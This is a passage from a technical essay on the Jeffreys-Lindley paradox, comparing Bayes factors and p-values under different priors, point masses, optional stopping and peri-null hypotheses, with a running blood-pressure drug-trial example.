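In *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020), the physicist Andrew Fowlie derives the same density. Fowlie starts from the fact that the p-value depends on z alone and looks for a prior under H1 that is likewise unaffected by the sample size. With θ0 taken as 0, the true effect in standard errors is θ√n/σ. The paper requires that neither the prior for θ nor the resulting prior for θ√n/σ depend on n. Changing n rescales θ, so the prior must have the same form at every scale. The only such density that is symmetric about 0 is c/|θ|, where c is now an arbitrary constant. It gives equal weight to effects between 0.01 and 0.1 mm, between 0.1 and 1 mm, and between 1 and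 10 mm.

This density isn't a probability distribution, though, because there are infinitely many such ranges both below 0.01 mm and above 10 mm, so the total weight is infinite. The average likelihood is infinite too, because values extremely close to zero all fit about as well as zero itself and together have infinite weight. To get a proper prior, Fowlie cuts the density off at a smallest and a largest effect.

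In the drug trial, these limits might be 0.01 and 10 mm in either direction. With z = 1.96, the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is 0.78 for 100 patients, 1.06 for 10,000 and 1.9 for a million, where the uniform alternative gives 117. Support for H0 therefore increases only slightly with n over this range. But with 100 million patients, a just significant change is about 0.002 mm, well below the smallest effect that H1 allows, and the Bayes factor is about 2 × 10¹⁶. Fowlie describes this as a delay, which could matter in practice because no real experiment can grow indefinitely.

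A smoother cut-off can make the delay almost absurdly long. The density

f(θ) = 1 / (2|θ| × [1 + ln(10/|θ|)]²)

on the range from −10 to +10 rises to infinity faster than |θ|^a for every a greater than −1, but the area under it is exactly 1. By the general proof, the posterior probability of H0 must still tend to 1. With a just significant result it reaches 95% only after more than 10¹⁸ patients. Lindley's condition that the density should not rise too rapidly is thus sufficient, as he said, but not necessary. A density that rises too fast for the limit to hold would have infinite area and couldn't be a prior probability distribution in the first place.

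Fowlie concludes that the Bayesian test compares an effect of exactly zero with one of about the size expected under H1, rather than with any nonzero effect. This is because any proper alternative has to make extremely small effects improbable, and so favours some scales of effect over others. If z is fixed, the estimated effect shrinks as the sample grows, and eventually it is closer to zero than to any size expected under H1. A researcher who was indifferent between all scales would have no reason to accept the result, but no probability distribution can represent that indifference.

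### Alternatives that shrink as the sample grows

The proof assumes that H1 stays the same while n changes. If the alternative narrows as n grows, the conflict can disappear. Bartlett made a related point in his 1957 comment, where he attributed the size of the effect to the length of the interval under H1 rather than to the point mass under H0. Shafer also blamed the alternative, objecting that a diffuse one gives too little probability to the values the data favour.

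Suppose the interval is always 20 standard errors long, which is 20 mm with 100 patients, 2 mm with 10,000 and 0.2 mm with a million. The √n in Lindley's formula then cancels, and a just significant result gives a Bayes factor of 1.17 in favour of H0 at every sample size. Each p-value now corresponds to one Bayes factor, as Fisher's practice seems to require.

The drawback is that H0 can never gain strong support. Even a sample mean of exactly θ0, the best possible result for H0, gives a Bayes factor of only 20/√(2π), or about 8. With c = ½, the probability that the drug does nothing could not rise above 89%, even if a billion patients had an average change of exactly zero. Shrinking the interval more slowly than the standard error avoids this ceiling but brings the paradox back. If the length falls like n^(−1/4), for example, the odds on H0 grow like n^(1/4).

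Wagenmakers and Ly have a related objection, which the blog Bayesian Spectacles quotes in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*. After seeing a small effect, they argue, one can always say that the alternative was too wide, and if this were a legitimate reply the data could never count in favour of H0. They are right about alternatives that someone adjusts after seeing the result. This is easiest to check with a normal alternative centred on θ0. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, writes the Bayes factor as

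BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp[−z²k / 2(1 + k)], where k = nτ²/σ²

Here τ is the standard deviation of the alternative, so k is the square of its width in standard errors. When |z| is greater than 1, the Bayes factor is smallest at k = z² − 1. For z = 1.96 the minimum is 0.47, at a width of about 1.7 standard errors. When |z| is 1 or less, the Bayes factor is never below 1 and approaches 1 as the width approaches zero. So if a defender of H1 may choose the width after seeing the data, no result raises the probability of H0.

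A width chosen in advance can legitimately depend on the sample size when the sample size carries information about the effect. A company that recruits 26,400 patients probably expects a small effect, since a trial of 100 would have been enough to find a large one. Someone who knows only that the company chose this size could reasonably use a narrower alternative than for a small trial, because the choice reflects what the company believes about the drug. If the trial were larger only because the company had received more funding, there would be no reason to change the prior. Dependence on n therefore cannot serve as a general rule for making Bayes factors agree with p-values.

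Keeping the alternative fixed does not settle how wide it should be, and the width matters a great deal at any given sample size. In Lovric's example of a just significant result from 5,000 observations, converted to the drug trial's units, an alternative with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm gives a Bayes factor of 0.62, slightly against H0, while one with a standard deviation of 20 mm gives 20.7 in its favour. For z = 1.96, the Bayes factor starts to favour H0 when the alternative's standard deviation exceeds about 6.4 standard errors. That is 6.4 mm in a trial with 100 patients but only 0.4 mm in a trial with 26,400, which is narrower than most people would choose for a blood-pressure drug. The general proof shows that the two researchers will eventually agree on H0 if z stays the same, but it does not establish which of them is right at the current sample size.

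### Ever wider alternatives

In the formula for the normal alternative, n and τ appear only in the product nτ². If z is unchanged, multiplying the number of patients by 100 therefore has the same effect on the Bayes factor as making the alternative ten times as wide. Starting from 100 patients and a standard deviation of 5 mm, either change raises the Bayes factor from 0.80 to 7.3. As τ increases without limit, BF01 does too, so the posterior probability of H0 approaches 1 even if the sample mean is ten standard errors from the null value.

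Bartlett noticed this in Lindley's example. He wrote that making the interval infinitely long gives a "silly answer", a posterior probability of 1 for H0. People might still want to use an infinitely wide prior because it works well for estimation. If the prior density of θ is the same everywhere on the line, the posterior is a normal curve centred on the sample mean, with the standard error as its standard deviation. Such a prior is improper, since its total area is infinite, but it seems a natural way to express ignorance about θ.

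A very wide prior fails in a test because a fixed amount of probability must be spread over the whole range of H1. With a standard deviation of 1,000 mm, a normal alternative gives less than 1% of its probability to changes between −10 and +10 mm, and almost all of it to changes that would kill the patient. As the alternative widens further, the share near any observable result tends to zero, so the test favors H0.

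Some statisticians use Lindley's name for this effect. Robert (1993), in *A Note on Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, defines the paradox by what happens when H1 has a normal prior and its spread grows without limit: the test then accepts H0 whatever the data. Robert's remedy was to lower the prior probability of H0 as the alternative widens. For a single observation x with standard deviation 1, and an alternative with standard deviation τ, the prior probability is

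P(H0) = 1 / (1 + √(2π) × τ)

The falling prior odds on H0 then offset the growing Bayes factor, and the posterior probability of H0 tends to 1/[1 + √(2π) exp(x²/2)]. For x = 1.96, this limit is 0.055, close to the p-value of 0.05.

Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, object that Robert's choice of prior is incoherent. As τ goes to infinity, the prior probability of H0 goes to zero but its posterior probability does not, and no data can make a hypothesis with zero probability probable. They consider every way the prior probability of H0 could depend on τ. Whatever the data, H0 becomes certain if its prior probability falls more slowly than 1/τ and impossible if it falls more quickly. Robert's choice lies between these cases, falling at the same rate as 1/τ. Villa and Walker conclude that an infinite τ does not work.

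They then propose a finite value for τ, chosen so that the Bayesian test rejects a true H0 as often as a classical test would. For a 5% test that rejects when the posterior probability is below 5%, they report τ = 0.44. This can't be correct, because under their formulas a result would have to be about six standard errors from zero to reject H0. Solving their equation gives a τ of about 2.1 and a prior probability for H0 of about 10%. Treating z as the single observation extends this to a sample of any size, and the alternative is then always about 2.1 standard errors wide. Their objective prior therefore also narrows the alternative as the sample grows, which puts the same ceiling on the evidence for H0.

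### Why the flat prior gives a different answer

Using the infinitely wide prior directly gives almost the opposite result from using a sequence of ever wider normal priors under H1, even though the flat prior seems to be the limit of that sequence. With the sequence, the posterior probability of H0 tends to 1. The direct calculation gives H0 a prior probability of ½ and H1 a flat density of height 1 along the whole line, multiplied by ½. For a single observation x, Bayes's theorem then gives H0 a posterior probability of 1/[1 + √(2π) exp(x²/2)], the same expression as Robert's limit. This probability is highest at x = 0, where it is about 0.285.

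Bioche and Druilhet (2016), in *Approximation of improper priors*, explain this by defining precisely what it means for a sequence of priors to approach an improper one. As a normal density widens, its height tends to zero everywhere, so it approaches a flat density of height 1 only if we multiply it by a constant that grows without limit. This doesn't affect estimation, because multiplying the whole prior by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged.

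The mixed prior has two parts, however, and the constant would have to multiply both. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) notes that the wide normal alternatives approach the flat prior, but a mixture of them with a point mass does not approach a mixture of the flat prior with that point mass. Multiplying only the H1 part would amount to raising its prior odds without limit. If neither part is rescaled, H1's probability in every bounded range goes to zero, and only the point mass on θ0 remains in the limit. The posteriors therefore converge to the correct limit, since that limiting prior implies a posterior probability of 1 for θ0.

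The figure of 0.285 is also arbitrary. It comes from giving the flat density a height of 1, and a height of 2 would lower the ceiling to 0.166. The total area is infinite in both cases, so there is no reason to prefer one height over the other.

### Which of the two is Lindley's paradox

Lovric objects that Robert's 1993 definition describes a different phenomenon from Lindley's and proposes calling that phenomenon Bartlett's anomaly. Lindley's paradox arises as the sample grows with the prior and z fixed, whereas Bartlett's anomaly arises as the prior widens with the data fixed.

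This reading of Lindley's article is correct. Lindley let n go to infinity and described the conflict as one between today's small sample and tomorrow's large one. Villa and Walker credit him with showing that an infinite variance makes a Bayesian choose H0 whatever the data, but that observation was Bartlett's. Lovric's main evidence, that Lindley's formula contains no term for the width of the prior, is weaker because Lindley left the term out by mistake. Lovric's appendix suggests that the omission was probably intentional, which is hard to reconcile with Lindley's apology or with Lovric's own remark that Lindley was unaware of the dependence on the prior's width until Bartlett pointed it out.

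In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert (2013) accepts that most of the literature treats the paradox as one about a growing sample, and that neither Lindley nor Jeffreys spelled out the difficulty with improper priors. Robert still regards that difficulty as the paradox's most important lesson. Robert also abandons the 1993 remedy as flawed, because it sets the prior probability of H0 from the height of H1's density at the single point θ0. Changing a density at one point changes no probabilities, so that height isn't well defined without a further condition such as continuity.

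Robert calls the two versions mathematically equivalent, and for normal data they are, because the average likelihood under H1 depends only on the width of the alternative in standard errors. Widening the alternative has the same effect as shrinking the standard error, so the general proof covers both versions.

Widening the alternative favours the null hypothesis, H0, only if the alternative's extreme values fit the data badly, which is not the case in every model. Bioche and Druilhet discuss an example in which H0 says that counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the alternatives include binomial distributions with the same mean and a number of trials N between some minimum and a maximum that increases without limit. Widening this alternative moves nearly all its probability to very large values of N. But a binomial distribution with a large N and a fixed mean is almost the same as a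 Poisson distribution, so these alternatives fit the data just as well as H0 does. The posterior probabilities therefore end up equal to the prior probabilities, whatever the data.

Keeping the names apart is also practical because the two effects have different remedies. Choosing a finite width, as Jeffreys did throughout his work, avoids Bartlett's silly answer but doesn't prevent the conflict in Lindley's example, where the width was finite from the start. Wagenmakers and Ly define the paradox in terms of a growing sample, as does *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, which treats the dependence of the Bayes factor on sample size at a fixed p-value as the deep issue.

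Robert objects to that version too, arguing that holding z fixed while n goes to infinity is of no statistical interest because z doesn't stay fixed as real data accumulate. It doesn't stay fixed within a single study that keeps collecting data, but Lindley was considering separate experiments, with larger and larger n, that report the same significance level.

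## What changes when the mass on the null value is reduced or removed

The general proof allows almost any prior distribution under the alternative, but it assumes a fixed prior probability c for the null value. Lindley wrote that it is "essential that the concentration on the null value exists". If c is reduced but stays positive, the paradox still occurs, though at a larger sample size. Setting c to zero changes the answer at every sample size.

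### A smaller mass

Lindley's table uses c = ½. Because the prior odds c/(1 − c) multiply the Bayes factor, lowering c from 50% to 1% divides the posterior odds on H0 by 99 at every sample size. The odds grow like √n, so the sample must be 99², or 9,801, times as large to restore them. In Lindley's example, the strong contrast at the 5% level then takes about a billion observations instead of 105,700. In the drug trial with the uniform alternative, it takes 259 million patients instead of 26,400, and a change in blood pressure of about 0.001 mm would be just significant. With c at 0.1%, the trial would need 26 billion patients, more than three times the world's population.

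A small c can therefore put the strong contrast out of practical reach, but it leaves the limit unchanged.

Making c small also doesn't change which hypothesis the data favour, because the Bayes factor doesn't contain c. Someone who gives "no effect" a prior probability of 1% and then sees a just-significant result from 26,400 patients will raise that probability to 16%. This person still thinks the drug probably does something, in line with the significance test, but regards the trial as evidence that it doesn't. With the uniform alternative, just-significant results begin to favour H0 at about 74 patients, whatever c is.

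The posterior probability of the null value would stop growing with the sample size n if its prior probability c fell so that the prior odds were proportional to 1/√n. But then someone who gave "no effect" a probability of 50% before a trial with 100 patients would have to give it 5.8% before a trial with 26,400, although nothing about the drug had changed.

### No mass

If c is zero, the prior is just a density, and the posterior probability of θ = θ0 is zero at every sample size. A flat prior, the simplest choice, gives a normal posterior centred on the sample mean. When z = 1.96, θ0 lies 1.96 standard errors below the sample mean, so the posterior probability that θ is below θ0 is the area of one tail, 2.5%.

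This is also the one-sided p-value, the probability of a sample mean at least this high if θ equals θ0. The two agree because the normal density depends only on the distance between x̄ and θ, so the area is the same whether θ is fixed and x̄ varies, as in a p-value, or x̄ is fixed and θ varies, as in a posterior.

A 95% credible interval contains θ with a posterior probability of 95%. Under the flat prior, the same symmetry makes it identical to the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the sample mean. For a just significant result in the drug trial, both intervals run from 0 to 3.92 mm with 100 patients and from 0 to 0.24 mm with 26,400. The probability that the drug raises blood pressure is 97.5% in both trials, but the larger trial also shows that the rise is too small to matter.

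The prior doesn't have to be flat for this to hold approximately. Campbell and Gustafson (2023), in *Defining a credible interval is not always possible with "point-null" priors*, prove that credible and confidence limits converge as n grows with z fixed, provided the prior density is continuous and positive at the null value. When n is large, such a density hardly varies within a few standard errors of the sample mean, so it cancels out of the posterior.

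The density proportional to θ² from the previous section fails this condition because it is zero at the null value. With that density, the probability that the drug lowers blood pressure tends to 0.13% instead of 2.5%. This still isn't Lindley's conflict, because the Bayesian is even surer that the effect is positive than the p-value suggests.

Lindley withdrew the comparison with confidence limits because of the match with the flat prior. Being 95% confident that θ differs from θ0 makes sense under a flat prior, but being 95% certain that θ equals θ0 requires prior mass on θ0, so the two statements rest on different prior beliefs.

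The one-sided p-value also corresponds to a flat prior, so one could try to defend the significance level in the same way. Lindley's answer was that there is a paradox only if, in some situations, a prior with a mass on the null value is reasonable and tail-area tests are common practice. He thought genetics and telepathy research provided such situations.

### How far the alternative can lower the probability of H0

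In 1987 the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published two articles, with comments and replies, on how much of the disagreement is due to the prior mass on the null value. In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987) kept this mass, c, at ½ and found the smallest posterior probability of H0 that any prior distribution under H1 could give. They did this for four sets of such distributions, each more restricted than the one before.

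| Alternatives allowed under H1 | Lowest probability of H0 when p = 0.05 | Lowest probability of H0 when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All distributions | 0.128 | 0.035 |
| Symmetric about θ0 | 0.227 | 0.068 |
| Symmetric, with density never rising away from θ0 | 0.290 | 0.109 |
| Normal, centred on θ0 | 0.321 | 0.133 |

With no restriction, the alternative that fits the data best puts all its probability on the sample mean. This gives a minimum posterior probability of 0.128 for H0, and Lindley's entries for very small samples fall below it. If the alternative must be symmetric about θ0, half of its probability moves to the mirror image of the sample mean on the other side of θ0, which fits the data so badly that the likelihood of H1 is roughly halved.

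If the density cannot increase with distance from θ0, the one that most favors the alternative is uniform, and for p = 0.05 it extends 2.8 standard errors to either side of θ0. For normal alternatives, the bound comes from the minimum Bayes factor of 0.47 found earlier.

All four bounds are the same at every sample size, because the most favourable alternative narrows with the standard error. The p-value and the posterior probability can therefore differ even in a small sample, although with a fixed alternative the gap widens as n grows. In Berger and Sellke's example, where the alternative is normal with standard deviation σ, a result with p = 0.05 gives H0 a posterior probability of 52% after 50 observations and 82% after 1,000.

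The bounds show a milder disagreement than Lindley's. A fall from 50% to 29% is evidence against H0, but much weaker evidence than most people take a p-value of 0.05 to be. Lowering the probability of H0 to 5% with the most favourable symmetric alternative would require starting with c = 0.15. Berger and Sellke doubted that a researcher could convince anyone by giving H0 a prior probability of 10% and rejecting it because the posterior probability was 5%.

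They also put the point in terms of frequencies. An astronomer looks back over many tests in which the truth later became known and half the null hypotheses were true, and picks out the tests with |z| between 1.96 and 2. If H0 is true, |z| falls in this range about 0.44% of the time. If H0 is false, the chance is at most 1.6%, even if the true effect is always the one most likely to produce such a result. The null hypothesis was therefore true in at least 22% of the selected tests. This differs from the 5% significance level, which is the share of true null hypotheses that a test rejects.

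### One-sided tests

Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, objected that most experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better, not merely whether there is a difference. This calls for a test of H0: θ ≤ 0 against H1: θ > 0, and the prior can give each hypothesis probability ½ without putting mass on any single value.

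For a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the posterior probability of this H0 is

P(θ ≤ 0 | data) = Φ(−z × √[k/(1 + k)]), where k = nτ²/σ²

and Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. Take a trial with 100 patients and z = 1.645, where the one-sided p-value is 0.05. The posterior probability of H0 is 12% if τ is 1 mm and 5.3% if τ is 5 mm, and it approaches 5% as τ increases without limit. Casella and Berger proved that the p-value is the exact lower bound for all symmetric priors whose density never rises away from zero, not just for normal ones.

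In a one-sided test, widening the prior does not have the effect Bartlett noticed. The prior spreads out under both hypotheses and loses probability near the data at the same rate under each, so neither gains. When H0 has a point mass, the prior spreads out only under H1, so widening it favors H0.

James Dickey and John Pratt, commenting on the exchange, were not persuaded that this defended p-values. If the p-value is the lowest posterior probability of H0 that any prior in the set gives, realistic priors give a higher one. Pratt added that the most favourable priors depend on the data, so real opinions may be far from them. This strengthens Berger and Sellke's case, since their bounds already exceed the p-value, but weakens a reconciliation that requires an extreme prior.

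Casella and Berger replied that they had claimed only that the p-value lies within or at the edge of the range of reasonable posterior probabilities. In some models it lies inside the range. For example, for a single observation of 2 from a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution, the p-value is 0.148, but a suitable uniform prior gives H0 a posterior probability of 0.119.

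### Whether the mass biases the test

Casella and Berger attributed the gap in the two-sided case to the mass on the null value, and supported this with a short argument. Suppose that H0 is θ ≤ 0, with prior probability ½, that the prior distribution under H1 is fixed, and that the sample mean is positive. H0's half of the prior probability can be spread over zero and the negative values in any way, but H0's posterior probability is highest when all of that half is on zero, because zero is the value under H0 closest to the data.

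A point mass therefore favours H0 as much as possible. With z = 1.645 and half the prior probability on zero, the posterior probability of H0 is at least 21%, even if all the probability under H1 is on the best-fitting value. Casella and Berger doubted that any prior with a point mass could be impartial.

This shows that the prior mass on the null value produces the gap, as Lindley would have agreed, but whether the charge of bias is fair depends on the hypothesis. Someone testing θ ≤ 0 has no reason to put all of H0's probability on 0, but someone testing θ = 0 has to, because H0 contains no other value.

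Berger and Sellke gave the example of vitamin C and the common cold. Most people are confident that the vitamin does no harm but think it quite possible that it has little or no effect. Spreading the probability of "no benefit" evenly over all harmful effects would misrepresent their opinion.

Stephen Vardeman, another commentator, explained both results by where the prior probability can go. With a point null, as the sample mean moves towards θ0, it passes the values that H1 favours, but H0's mass is "trapped" at θ0. In a one-sided test, H0's prior probability can lie well away from θ0, and the posterior probability of H0 can then be small.

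Carl Morris tested the two accounts on an election. A candidate, Allen, needs more than half the votes, and three polls of different sizes each give a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Past elections were close, so Morris used a normal prior for Allen's share θ, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

Berger and Sellke applied the same data to a comparison of two new treatments, where θ is the proportion of pairs in which the first does better. They put half the prior probability on θ being exactly 50%, since both treatments might be useless, and spread the other half according to Morris's distribution.

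| Successes in sample | One-sided p-value | Probability that θ ≤ 50%, without a mass | Probability that θ = 50%, with a mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.021 | 0.204 | 0.436 |
| 115 of 200 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.302 |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.387 |

The smallest poll should not reassure Allen much, because 75% support is implausible even if he is ahead. As the sample grows, the posterior probability falls towards the p-value if the prior puts no mass on the null value. With such a mass, the probability falls at first and then rises, and it would be about 85% in a sample of 200,000 with z = 2.03.

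The last two columns concern different hypotheses, but the mass also changes the answer to Allen's question of whether θ exceeds 50%. After the largest poll, the probability that it does is 98% without the mass and about 60% with it.

Morris concluded that p-values work well when a study is large enough to detect effects of a typical size. If Allen's true support is 55%, the smallest poll has an 11.5% chance of producing a result significant at the one-sided 5% level, and the largest has a 99.8% chance. Berger and Sellke replied that this rule fails when H0 is an exact value. Their sample of 2,000 is as able to detect a 5-point effect as the largest poll, but the probability of H0 is still many times the p-value.

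They therefore saw Casella and Berger's result as further evidence against p-values, because it means the same p-value has to be interpreted differently depending on the hypothesis. James Berger later repeated the factual point without the polemic, writing that Fisher's and Jeffreys's numbers differ mainly for precise hypotheses and would often be similar in one-sided tests.

Casella and Berger thought hypothesis testing was inappropriate for most problems of this kind and recommended a confidence interval, rather than trying to convert one measure into the other. Jack Good observed that the two articles address different questions, one about testing a special value and the other about telling two directions apart. That seems right, and it means neither result refutes the other.

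### Credible intervals under a mixed prior

Reporting an interval doesn't avoid the problem if the prior still puts mass on the null value. Campbell and Gustafson point out that there may then be no credible interval with the chosen probability.

One of their examples, converted to the drug trial's units, has 100 patients and an average change of 2.05 mm. The prior puts half its probability on zero and half on a normal alternative with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The one-sided 95% confidence interval contains every value above 0.41 mm. The matching credible interval would start at a limit with exactly 5% of the posterior probability below it.

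No limit has exactly 5% of the probability below it. Negative values have a total probability of 0.9%, zero has 55.5% and positive values have 43.6%, so the probability below the limit jumps from 0.9% to 56.4% as the limit moves up past zero. An interval that starts at zero has a probability of 99.1% if it includes zero and 43.6% if it doesn't. Campbell and Gustafson use the term "incredibility interval" for the range of levels that the jump skips. This range widens as the sample grows if z stays fixed.

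One can make the interval's probability exactly 95% by including zero at random, with a probability of 92.6%. Clarke (2024), in *Invited Discussion*, describes this as splitting the point. If the posterior probability of zero is high enough, a two-sided 95% interval constructed this way is sometimes the single value zero and sometimes empty. Campbell and Gustafson use the procedure to show how strange an exact interval would have to be, but they don't recommend it.

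The lack of a one-sided credible interval with a probability of exactly 95% is a less serious problem than it sounds. Statisticians face the same difficulty whenever a parameter can take only separate values, and they can ask for a probability of at least 95% instead. Here that gives the interval from zero upwards, including zero. The disagreement over zero remains, because the confidence interval excludes it and no one-sided credible interval with a probability above 43.6% can.

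Some researchers test H0 with a Bayes factor and then report a credible interval calculated as if H1 were certainly true, which Campbell and Gustafson warn is inconsistent. With a barely significant result from 26,400 patients, such an interval runs from about 0 to 0.24 mm. But the same researcher assigns 95% probability to an effect of exactly zero, so the nonzero values in this "95% interval" have a total probability of less than 5%.

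Campbell and Gustafson also claim that the paradox affects estimation only if the prior contains a point mass. This partly answers Wagenmakers and Ly, who hold that the paradox does not require one. A Bayes factor may keep favouring a narrow continuous prior over a wide one, but an interval based on both priors together still approaches the confidence interval. Clarke notes that with a point mass, Bayesian intervals and Bayes factors agree with each other but differ from the frequentist result.

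The claim is slightly too strong because its proof requires the prior density to be finite at the null value. The density with the smooth cut-off in the previous section rises to infinity at zero without putting a mass there. If z stays at 1.96 as n grows, nearly all the posterior probability comes to lie within any small fraction of a standard error of zero. The credible interval then includes zero, while the confidence interval barely excludes it. This happens only at sample sizes far beyond any real experiment, so the claim holds for ordinary continuous priors.

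### Sampling until the result is significant

Lindley ended his article with "optional stopping", in which an experimenter keeps collecting data and stops when the result looks striking. Critics had suspected this in telepathy research. In the cases discussed so far, the results that just reached significance each came from a separate experiment with its own sample size.

Suppose the drug does nothing and a researcher recalculates z after every patient. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest values of |z| grow like √(2 ln ln n). This growth is extremely slow but has no upper limit, so |z| will eventually pass 1.96 with probability one. The 5% error rate applies only to a sample size chosen in advance. Testing just twice, after 100 and 200 patients, raises it to 8.3%.

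The likelihood of the data doesn't depend on why the researcher stopped, so the posterior probability is the same as for a fixed sample. In the drug trial with the uniform alternative and c = ½, a researcher who stops at z = 1.96 should give H0 a probability of 29% after 10 patients, 54% after 100 and 95% after 26,400. Since z eventually reaches 1.96 under either hypothesis, the only evidence is how many patients that took. It usually happens quickly if the drug has a sizeable effect and often takes much longer if the drug has none. Lindley concluded that a Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule will not be wrong on average.

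*Optional stopping with Bayes Factors* separates three meanings of the claim that Bayes factors can handle optional stopping. The first is that the stopping rule does not affect the calculation, as Lindley argued. The second is that posterior probabilities are calibrated, so that among many experiments ending with a 95% posterior probability for H0, H0 is true in 95%, provided the prior describes how often it is true. The third concerns how often a Bayes factor misleads when H0 is true, which can be calculated without giving H0 a prior probability.

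Let B be the Bayes factor against H0, that is, 1/BF01. Each new observation multiplies B by the observation's probability under H1, given the earlier data, divided by its probability under H0. If H0 is true, the average of this multiplier is

sum over outcomes of P(outcome | H0) × P(outcome | H1) / P(outcome | H0) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | H1) = 1

B therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, never becomes negative and on average neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching k, and let q be the chance of ever getting there. The average amount at the end is then at least qk, but it can't exceed the initial 1, so q is at most 1/k. If the drug does nothing, the chance that the Bayes factor against H0 ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the trial continues. (This assumes that nobody adjusts the alternative along the way.)

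The factor √n that produces Lindley's paradox also provides this protection. In the drug trial, a Bayes factor of 20 against H0 requires a z of 3.2 after 100 patients, 4.0 after 26,400 and 4.4 after a million. The required z² grows like ln n, while the largest values of z² under a true null hypothesis grow only like 2 ln ln n, so the required value eventually exceeds them.

Good had proposed building a similar protection into the p-value by multiplying it by √(n/100) and capping the result at 0.5. A p-value of 0.05 from 10,000 patients would then become 0.5.

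A continuous prior gives no such protection when θ is exactly zero. A researcher can keep sampling until the 95% credible interval excludes zero, and will then be about 97.5% sure of the direction of an effect that doesn't exist. With a proper prior this isn't incoherent, because the researcher gave θ = 0 no probability. Averaged over the prior, such statements about direction are right as often as their stated probabilities imply. But this gives little reassurance to someone who thinks the drug may do nothing.

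The mass on the null value reduces the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis but increases the chance of missing a very small real effect. If the drug raises blood pressure by 0.12 mm, about half of trials with 26,400 patients will produce a Bayes factor of 19 or more in favour of no effect.

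## Replacing the point mass with a narrow peak

Removing the point mass altogether leaves a single density for θ and no null hypothesis to accept. A smaller change keeps both hypotheses but spreads H0's probability over a narrow continuous peak around θ0. Statisticians call this a peri-null hypothesis. In the drug trial, the peak might put most of its probability on effects of no more than a few tenths of a millimetre.

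If the conflict with significance tests survives this change, Lindley was wrong to call the concentration on the null value essential. He meant a point mass, not just a narrow peak. In a 1986 comment that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, he wrote that the result depends on a "sharp" prior, which he defined as one where the probability of θ = 0 is greater than zero.

### When a point can stand for a small region

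Many people who use point null hypotheses don't take them literally. In *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963), Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage described the null hypothesis as a "hazily defined small region" rather than a point. On this view, the point mass is a convenient approximation, and the question is how small the region has to be for the approximation to work.

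James Berger and Mohan Delampady found in *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (1987) that a point mass is a reasonable approximation to a narrow peak about half a standard error wide. For a just significant result, spreading H0's probability evenly over half a standard error changes the Bayes factor by only 3%. Jeffreys had allowed a width of a whole standard error in 1935.

This condition gets stricter as the sample grows. Half a standard error is 0.5 mm with 100 patients, 0.05 mm with 10,000 and 0.005 mm with a million. A researcher whose null hypothesis covers effects of up to about 0.1 mm can therefore use a point mass in a small trial but not in a very large one. Lindley's general claim concerns the limit of ever larger samples, which is where the approximation fails.

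The physicist Robert Cousins, in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, combines this condition with one on the alternative. The paradox arises when three widths differ greatly:

width of H0 ≪ standard error ≪ width of H1

Under the right-hand inequality, most of H1 fits the data badly, which is why the data support H0. If the left-hand inequality holds, spreading H0's probability over its small region does not materially affect the paradox.

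Cousins's opening example shows how much depends on the width of H1. In July 2012, two collaborations at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson. Each had a signal about five standard errors from zero, which makes the likelihood of "no new particle" 3.7 millionths of the likelihood of the best-fitting production rate. If H1 is normal with a standard deviation equal to the measured rate, which is five standard errors, the data are more than 30,000 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The Higgs discovery didn't produce the paradox, because the data would favor H0 only if H1's standard deviation were at least 268,000 standard errors, which would make rates 50,000 times the measured one quite possible.

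A search for a new force is different, because the force's strength could lie anywhere in a very wide range. With a signal of four standard errors, the Bayes factor favours H0 once H1 is about 3,000 standard errors wide, and Cousins reports that some particle-physics experiments are in that position. Replacing the point null with a peak can strengthen the evidence for H0 here. A normal peak one-tenth of a standard error wide raises the Bayes factor by 8%, while a peak as wide as the standard error multiplies it by 39, because a deviation of four standard errors is then much less surprising under H0.

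### Wagenmakers and Ly's argument

Wagenmakers and Ly point out that escaping the paradox by rejecting point masses requires two premises: that a point null hypothesis is never exactly true, and that the paradox arises only if such a hypothesis has its own prior probability. They reject both, but only the second contradicts their reading of the paradox.

They first observe that one can state the conflict in terms of the Bayes factor, which doesn't contain the prior probability c. This is a good reply to someone who thinks c is too large, but it doesn't answer an objection to the point mass itself, because the Bayes factor still uses the likelihood of H0 at the single value θ0.

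Their main argument replaces that value with a normal distribution. Suppose that θ has standard deviation g around θ0 under H0 and a larger standard deviation τ under H1. The sample mean differs from θ by a random error with standard deviation s, so its own standard deviation is √(g² + s²) under H0 and √(τ² + s²) under H1. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two normal densities at the observed mean:

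BF01 = √[(τ² + s²)/(g² + s²)] × exp{−(z²s²/2) × [1/(g² + s²) − 1/(τ² + s²)]}

Setting g to zero gives the formula for a point mass. For any g above zero, as s shrinks with z fixed, the exponent tends to 0 and the square root tends to τ/g, which is greater than 1 because g is smaller than τ. A just significant result from a large enough sample will therefore favour H0, even though neither hypothesis gives any single value a positive probability. Wagenmakers and Ly need only assume that H0 is more concentrated around θ0 than H1, a condition they call "so mild as to be almost tautological".

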